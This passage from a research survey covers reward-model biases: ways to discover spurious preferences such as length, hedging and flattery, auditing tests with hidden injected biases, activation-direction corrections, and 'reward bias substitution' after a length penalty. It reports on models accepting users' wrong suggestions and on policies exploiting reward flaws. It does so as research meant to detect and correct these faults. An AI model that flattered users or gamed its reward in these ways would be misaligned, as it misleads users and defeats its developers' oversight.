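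The next stage tests whether a trained model relies on the feature, by editing the feature out of a text and checking whether the model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava ran this test on BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten features that predicted the labels, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. One feature multiplied the odds of a particular label by ten, yet neither model used it. A strong pattern in preference data is therefore a reason to test the reward model, but not evidence that the model has learned it.

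The researchers ran only the discovery stages on RewardBench2 and did not test a reward model. Their strongest finding was in the safety questions, where apologetic refusals raised the odds of the associated label 161-fold. This probably isn't a bias, because refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request. In the questions testing precise instructions, none of the 95 candidates survived, which could mean that there are no shortcuts or that short programs can't express them.

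RewardExplainer starts from the reward model instead of the data. Given two answers and the reward model's preference, it proposes a reason for the preference, such as "restates the user's situation". It then tests the reason by adding this behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the reason is right, the first change should raise the score and the second should lower it. Requiring both results gives some of the protection of a double rewrite. For example, if the rewriter's corrections raise every score, the first test becomes easier to pass but the second becomes harder.

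He and colleagues trained the explainer on the results of these tests, so it learned to propose reasons that pass. For FsfairX, 48.4% of its reasons passed both tests, compared with 35.6% of GPT-4o's without this training. If an irrelevant reason were equally likely to raise or lower a score, it would pass both tests 25% of the time. The trained explainer is clearly better than guessing, but more than half of its reasons fail at least one test.

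The researchers identified six suspected biases from 50 pairs scored by RM-Mistral. Some were familiar, such as padding and assertive wording. Others were more specific, such as restating the user's situation, mentioning uses nobody asked about, and adding precise-looking estimates of uncertainty. In their example of the last of these, adding an unsupported "roughly 80–90% confidence" makes "You can expect around 70% accuracy" sound more credible. A developer looking only for overconfidence would probably have missed this bias because it looks like modesty.

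It is a judgement that these behaviours add nothing, though. Restating a worried user's situation may show them that the assistant has understood it. The researchers also didn't compare the reward model's preferences with those of its raters, so the six findings are possible gaps to investigate, not measured ones.

When answers are very short, researchers can test every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary, up to about 256,000, as the answer. One model's highest-scoring answers were variations on "love", "wonder" and "hope". Its lowest-scoring answers included "killers" and "massacres", but also "pathologist" and "blacks".

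The models gave systematically low scores to terms for some groups, including Black people, Jews and gay people. The researchers suspect that training on harmlessness ratings taught the models to associate these terms with abuse. The models also overvalued common words, and models from the same developer often disagreed. One-word answers are far from normal use, but the researchers didn't have to suspect any of these biases in advance to find them.

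### Testing the auditors

A search that finds no biases in a model may have missed them. Researchers can test the search method by hiding known biases in a model and asking auditors to look for them.

Marks and co-authors built an auditing test in 2025 around 52 invented reward-model biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) reports that not all the auditing teams succeeded, even after tens of hours of work. Those teams knew there was something to find, but a developer checking an ordinary product doesn't know that and has no list of biases for checking whether the search is complete.

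Kocher and colleagues propose a method that could give auditors a head start. They run the same ordinary web text through a model before and after a stage of training. At each position they calculate

change = score of the token after training − score before training

and note which tokens rose most. They then count how often each token appears in these lists. A model trained on documents about baking, for example, may give "cake" a higher score even in the middle of unrelated text. In models with injected biases, one pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases.

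This method examines the policy, so it could reveal a habit that arose during training even if the reward model looked harmless. It is less suited to habits such as agreeableness, which no single word expresses. Some behaviours appear only in certain contexts, and the researchers found more of them when they used text in several languages.

### Comparing ratings with outcomes

None of these methods can show whether the answers people choose are good for them. To find out, a developer has to follow up with people after they use an answer.

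Arena has begun to publish measures other than votes, but they don't measure whether answers benefit users. According to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it started ranking models by factual accuracy as well as preference in July 2026. A model that ranks much higher on preference than on accuracy may be winning votes with answers whose errors voters don't notice. In the same month, Arena introduced rankings produced by reward models trained on millions of its votes. If these differ from the rankings by votes, the reward models may not match raters' preferences. Agreement between the two rankings would not show that answers benefit users, because both are based on the same voters' preferences.

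Arena also uses behaviour to rank AI agents, which carry out tasks such as writing and running code. It records whether users download the resulting files, express disapproval or have to try again. A download is closer to an outcome than a vote is, but the user may still find the file useless.

Behavioural measures can also mislead, as two of Arena's corrections show. Its original "steerability" score measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out. Suppose one model makes 20 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 18, while another makes two and fixes one. The first scores 90% and the second 50%, even though the second made far fewer mistakes. In September 2026, Arena changed the score to count every turn it could judge, so that models also got credit for getting things right the first time. Two weeks later, it corrected a similar fault in its measure of how well models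 recover from failed commands, which had ignored sessions without any failures.

To find out whether an answer caused an outcome, a developer should assign answers to users at random, as the Planorama experiment did with plans. Otherwise, students who choose worked solutions, for example, may already have been struggling, so their poor results would be weak evidence of the solutions' effect.

Smaller effects require more people to detect. If one kind of answer raises the success rate from 50% to 60%, a test needs nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level. If the rise is only to 55%, the test needs almost 1,600 in each group. Developers with millions of users can easily find that many people, but a typical laboratory study can't.

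### An audit a developer could run

Suppose a company makes a study assistant for statistics and trains it on contractors' ratings. It wants to know whether higher-rated answers help students learn. It would need:

- **Shared comparisons.** 1,000 prompts from students who agree to take part, each with two answers from the current model. Three contractors, the student who wrote the prompt and the reward model all judge the same pair. A statistics teacher with plenty of time marks any errors.
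- **Rewritten pairs.** 400 answers rewritten twice for each suspected feature, such as lists or praise. Contractors, students and the reward model compare the two rewrites.
- **An open search.** The pairs on which the reward model and most contractors disagree. A language model proposes explanations from half of them, and the company tests these on the other half.
- **A follow-up.** 800 other students, each randomly assigned either worked solutions or hints. They rate the help at once, solve a new problem without the assistant a week later, and then say which kind of help they would choose next time.

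The follow-up needs different students because anyone who compared both answers has already seen the worked solution. The company should select these students at random and pay them to return, so that the results don't depend on the few who enjoy giving feedback.

The company should first check how often the contractors agree with one another. If they agree on 73% of pairs, a reward model that matches a contractor on 70% is doing about as well as another contractor would. It could still have a strong bias that affects only some pairs, so the company then has to compare the results feature by feature. These are some possible findings:

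| Finding | What it would show |
|---|---|
| In rewritten pairs, contractors choose the list 55% of the time and the reward model 80% | The reward model exaggerates the contractors' preference |
| Contractors and the reward model choose the longer answer 65% of the time, and students 50% | The reward model has learned the contractors' taste, but students don't share it |
| Contractors and students often choose answers in which the teacher found errors | Neither group can check the answers well enough, and adding more of the same raters won't help |
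| Students choose worked solutions 70% of the time, but 60% of those given hints solve the later problem, against 50% of those given solutions | Students' immediate choices are a poor guide to what helps them learn |
| The hints group gives lower ratings at first, but most of its students choose hints again after the test | Collecting ratings later would bring them closer to benefit |

With 400 rewritten pairs, the margin of error on a share near 50% is about five percentage points, so a difference between 55% and 80% would be clear, but one between 55% and 58% could easily be due to chance. If the company tests dozens of features, a few will appear to matter by chance, so it should retest those features on new pairs before acting on the results.

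The company might also find no differences. That would be good evidence about the features and students it tested, but not about the answers a newly trained policy might write. If the two groups of students did equally well a week later, the company could reasonably give students whichever kind of help they prefer.

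## Whether correcting a bias closes the gap

If an audit shows that a reward model overvalues long answers, developers can remove that preference and train again. However, the correction can go too far, or it can push the policy towards another feature that the reward model also overvalues.

### Corrections that go too far

Fein and colleagues tested an older public reward model based on DeBERTa and four newer ones whose developers had curated the training data to prevent length bias. For a set of school maths problems, the researchers had a small Llama model write a correct solution (171 words on average) and a wrong one of similar length (184 words), then expand the correct one to about 477 words. A reward model that scores only correctness should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often before and after the expansion.

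| Reward model | Prefers the correct solution when it is short | When it is long | When it is long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa has the traditional bias toward length. It couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of the same length, but it usually picked a long solution. The four newer models have the opposite bias, and AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the wrong solution to the long correct one 44% of the time. Some of the expanded solutions may contain new mistakes that deserve a lower score, but these probably don't explain the whole drop, which ranged from 7.5 to 25 points across models for the same solutions.

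Hedging a correct answer also reduced how often the models preferred it to a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. On multiple-choice maths questions, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a plain wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

Two of the biases were new to research on reward models. When a question listed several possible answers, DeBERTa favoured the last and the newer models tended to favour the first. Rewards also rose or fell with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. These correlations averaged only about 0.1, but all five reward models gave higher scores to answers typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. Answers in that style may be better, so the correlation doesn't prove that the reward models favour the style itself.

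### Removing a direction from the model

The last column of the table shows the effect of a correction that requires no retraining. A reward model converts the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, its activations, and computes the reward from them. Fein and colleagues average the activations for long answers, subtract the average for short ones, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents length. They then remove that direction from the activations h of every new answer:

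h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the activations extend along the length direction, and α sets how much of this component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it.

Suppose the reward depends on only two activations, one that tracks length and one that tracks quality, and equals half the length activation plus the quality activation. A long answer with activations (3, 2) gets 3.5, and a better short answer with (1, 2.5) gets 3.0. Setting the length activation to zero for both answers changes the rewards to 2.0 and 2.5, so the better answer gets the higher reward.

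The correction narrowed the gap between short and long solutions in all five models and hardly changed the results for short ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. DeBERTa's gap closed because the model now did slightly worse than guessing on both short and long solutions, since removing its preference for length couldn't make it able to recognise a correct solution.

The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. But removing a direction can remove useful information along with the bias. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers and measured how closely the label a reward model favoured matched the model's own accuracy. Removing the confidence directions completely raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing half left Skywork-Llama-8B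 at 0.35. Developers therefore have to tune the correction for each reward model.

The method did not reliably reduce sycophancy. When researchers added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that reward models had answered correctly on their own, the models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction that separates agreement from disagreement cut this rate for AllenAI-Llama-8B from 50% to 36% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. However, when the model was wrong and the user was right, it now accepted the user's answer 37% of the time, down from 83%. On school maths, the rate at which it accepted wrong suggestions rose from 76% to 89%.

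Length bias is easier to correct because long and short answers differ mainly along one direction in the model's activations. Using those activations, a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly in four of the five models, but it did much worse once the researchers had removed one direction. Agreement with a correct user is harder to distinguish from agreement with a mistaken one. Even before any direction was removed, the classifier scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing. Removing agreement therefore removes both kinds. To penalise only agreement with mistaken users, a reward model has to detect whether the user is right.

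Removing the length direction improved the selected answers only modestly. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The whole gain came from DeBERTa, and the other four models' accuracy changed by 0.2 percentage points or less.

This test also showed a problem with an earlier correction, locally weighted regression (LWR), which estimates how reward changes with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval, LWR cut the average strength of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n selection compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers the correlation's average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Some prompts get both longer answers and higher scores, so a correction can remove the overall trend without removing the bias that affects selection.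 With one reward model, LWR lowered accuracy on the maths problems from 71.5% to 67.9%.

### When one bias replaces another

Even when a developer removes one bias from the reward, the correction can create other problems. Training then puts more pressure on features that the reward model also overvalues and that tend to occur with the corrected one. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution.

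They demonstrated it by training a small Llama model with Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and a penalty for length:

reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

They ran the training four times at each of three values of λ: 0, 4 and 8.

| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 80% | 84% |
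| Chance that a correct answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those questions and answer length would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor trivia accuracy, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the damage.

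Hedges make answers longer, and reward models already score them lower, so a length penalty further trains the policy to drop them. This explains the rise in confidence, but the rise is small compared with the 15-point fall in trivia accuracy, and the experiment doesn't show that one caused the other. A policy trained to be brief may also work through less of a problem before answering.

The penalty was also severe. At λ = 8, cutting 100 tokens from an answer raised its score by 8 points, while the average gap between this reward model's scores for good and bad answers on RewardBench2 is about 20 points. Skywork-Llama-8B already penalised long solutions in the maths test, although it slightly favoured longer answers on AlpacaEval. A milder penalty might have done less harm.

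Length is also linked to sycophancy. The researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter on average. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, although in the training experiment it had no clear effect on how often the model gave in to users.

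Lamparth and colleagues classify the result of a correction by comparing the policies trained before and after it:

| Change in true quality | No other spurious feature changes | Another spurious feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the length-penalty experiment as harmful substitution. The category can also depend on the data used to estimate the bias. A correction for length bias based on human ratings may lead to a different outcome than one based on an LLM judge's ratings.

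### Why a fixed test can miss the difference

Developers usually check a correction by scoring a fixed set of answers with the old and new reward models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no measure calculated from such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection. This holds even if the set includes the true quality of every answer.

An example based on their proof shows why:

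1. Each answer has a length, a level of confidence and a quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the reward model adds up all three. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus quality.
2. Four developers use these reward models to train four different starting models. They all check the correction on the same test set, so they all get identical results.
3. The features go together differently in the four models' answers. In some, for example, short answers tend to be more confident.
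4. If the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and β is 1, optimal training raises the average of a feature by the sum of its correlations with every rewarded feature, including 1 for itself.

With no correlation between confidence and quality, the results are:

| Starting model | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Rise in confidence, old → corrected reward | Rise in quality, old → corrected reward | Outcome |
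|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Successful mitigation |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 0.5 → 1 | Contaminated success |
| C | −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.5 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Harmful substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 1 → 1 | 1.5 → 1 | Overcorrection |

Model C's longer answers are less confident and better than its shorter ones. Rewarding length therefore held confidence down and raised quality, and the correction ended both effects. The test set can't show this because it doesn't record which features occur together in model C's own answers.

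The published proof uses a positive correlation between the two spurious features, so the second one becomes less common after the correction. Under the definition, any change counts as redirection, even a reduction that users might welcome. The proof still works if the correlation is negative, as in the table. The second feature then becomes more common, which is more worrying.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail, not that it usually does. An exception is a test set made up of the starting model's own answers. A developer can weight each of these answers by e^(r/β), the factor from the optimisation formula, to estimate what training would do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

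Tests that only check which answer scores higher also miss changes in the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves the rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty coefficient β. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the scores, so the policy may behave differently for that reason alone.

### Testing the trained policy

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward bias and found that none had enough evidence to show a successful correction. In five, answer quality fell in at least one setting. Another 12 reported better answers after training or selection, but didn't report whether other spurious features on a stated list had changed. The remaining 13 didn't measure the quality of the resulting answers. The five works where quality fell include the one on removing directions, led by Fein and Lamparth, because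 that method produced worse answers with one of the five reward models.

This doesn't mean that most corrections fail. The standard is strict, and most of the works simply lack the measurements to meet it. To supply them, the researchers recommend that a developer:

- use the old and corrected reward models for best-of-n selection or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families;
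- compare the resulting answers on length, confidence and sycophancy as well as quality, using a judge that doesn't share the reward model's criteria;
- report how much the correction changed the spread of the scores;
- try weaker versions if quality doesn't improve. If half the correction helps, the full version was too strong. If no version helps, the feature probably carried useful information.

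They also prove that measuring the trained policies is enough to identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the outcomes are defined by changes in quality and in the other features. Measuring true quality is the hard part in practice. The guarantee also covers only the features on the developer's list, so a test of length, confidence and sycophancy could still miss an increase in mentions of goblins.

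### Corrections that adapt

A correction that suits one set of prompts may be wrong for another, as the work on adaptive length correction showed. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing which biases to correct for each new dataset. The method changes only the weights that convert a reward model's activations into a score.

BiasReducer first learns to recognise features such as length, confidence and sycophancy in the activations, using deliberate rewrites and natural differences between answers. For each feature, it finds the strongest adjustment that keeps any loss of accuracy on held-out preference data within a set limit. Given a new dataset, it ranks the features without using preference labels, based on how strongly the rewards vary with each feature and how much each adjustment would change the scores. One version applies only the top adjustment,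 and the other combines several.

The combined version raised the average accuracy of five reward models by 8.3 points on RM-Bench-Hard, where the worse answer has the more attractive style, and by 6.9 points on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain, 18.0 points, came on Arena-StyleConflict, a test the researchers built from Arena votes in which style conflicts with the voters' choices. Retraining the reward models with an existing method raised accuracy on that test by only 4.8 points.

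The original models matched the voters on only 33% of the Arena-StyleConflict pairs, so the 18-point gain brought them to about 51%. A reward model that ignored style and otherwise picked at random would score 50%. The correction seems to have removed much of a misleading style preference, but the corrected models were still poor at identifying the answers that voters chose.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) describes a different method, CIRM, which identifies individual neurons whose activity rises or falls with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the prompt. When the reward model scores an answer, CIRM replaces these neurons' activity with typical values from 500 examples, to estimate what the scores would be if the answers being compared had the same style. It changes fewer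 than 2% of neurons, most of them in early layers.

In one example, the reward model FsfairX scored a nicely formatted explanation of autumn leaves that included a made-up "autumn hormone" 0.016 points above a plain, correct one. CIRM reversed the order, putting the correct answer 0.063 points ahead. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, though, both gaps mean that either answer is about equally likely to be preferred.

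The researchers compared CIRM with a fixed length penalty and LWR on RM-Bench. These are the results for FsfairX:

| Correction | Better answer has the nicer style | Worse answer has the nicer style | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| LWR | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

LWR gained 30 points on the hard pairs, where style was misleading, and lost 29 on the easy pairs, where style was helpful. It mostly replaced a preference for long answers with a preference for short ones. CIRM avoided this trade-off on this model largely by changing very little. With GRM, a smaller reward model, CIRM gained 1.9 points on the hard pairs and lost 0.5 on the easy ones. The fixed penalty had the best overall score with both models.

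A gain on RM-Bench-Hard alone can't show whether BiasReducer has made a reward model better at judging answers or has just made it penalize style. BiasReducer limits how much accuracy the model can lose, which gives some protection against the latter, but results on the easy pairs would be better evidence.

Both teams also tested the effect on language models. Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to label preference data and trained Llama 3 8B on the labels with DPO. CIRM raised the trained model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 47.5% to 50.1%, about the same as the 49.6% achieved with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The fixed length penalty lowered the win rate to 40.2%, even though the penalty had scored better on RM-Bench. But when they trained Gemma 2 9B on GRM's labels, CIRM lowered the win rate from 57.2% to 56.6%, so the paper's statement that CIRM consistently improves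 alignment is too strong.

Liu and colleagues came closer to the recommended test of trained policies. They used the original and corrected versions of one reward model for best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, with two language models from different families. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the answers produced with the corrected version less verbose and less sycophantic, and similar in quality. Those three measures don't include confidence, which rose when Lamparth and colleagues penalised length. A lower sycophancy score also doesn't show whether the models still agreed with users who were right.

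### Benchmarks, judges and users

None of these corrections has had a test in which users tried the resulting answers.

| Work | How researchers tested the reward model | How they tested the resulting answers | Judgements by users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing directions | Answer keys and RewardBench2 | Answer key for maths, LLM judge for AlpacaEval | None |
| Length-penalty experiment | – | Answer keys and the model's stated confidence | None |
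| BiasReducer | Bias benchmarks and past Arena votes | Claude Sonnet 5 | Past Arena votes |
| CIRM | RewardBench and RM-Bench | GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | None |

Answer keys are a reasonable substitute for users when the question has a correct answer. Someone who asks a trivia question wants the right answer, so the fall from 56% to 41% would matter to users. For advice or writing, the tests rely mainly on LLM judges, which have their own biases. If a correction makes answers more flattering, a judge that favors flattery may rate them higher, and the test could miss that one bias has replaced another.

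Of these tests, Arena votes come closest to measuring users' own preferences because the voters wrote the prompts, though each vote still records an immediate choice. Bharadwaj and colleagues collected new human judgements to check their counterfactual data augmentation, but the participants judged answers to other people's prompts.

Most of this work therefore addresses the gap between raters and the reward model. A perfect correction for length would give the student with the statistics exam shorter worked solutions rather than hints.
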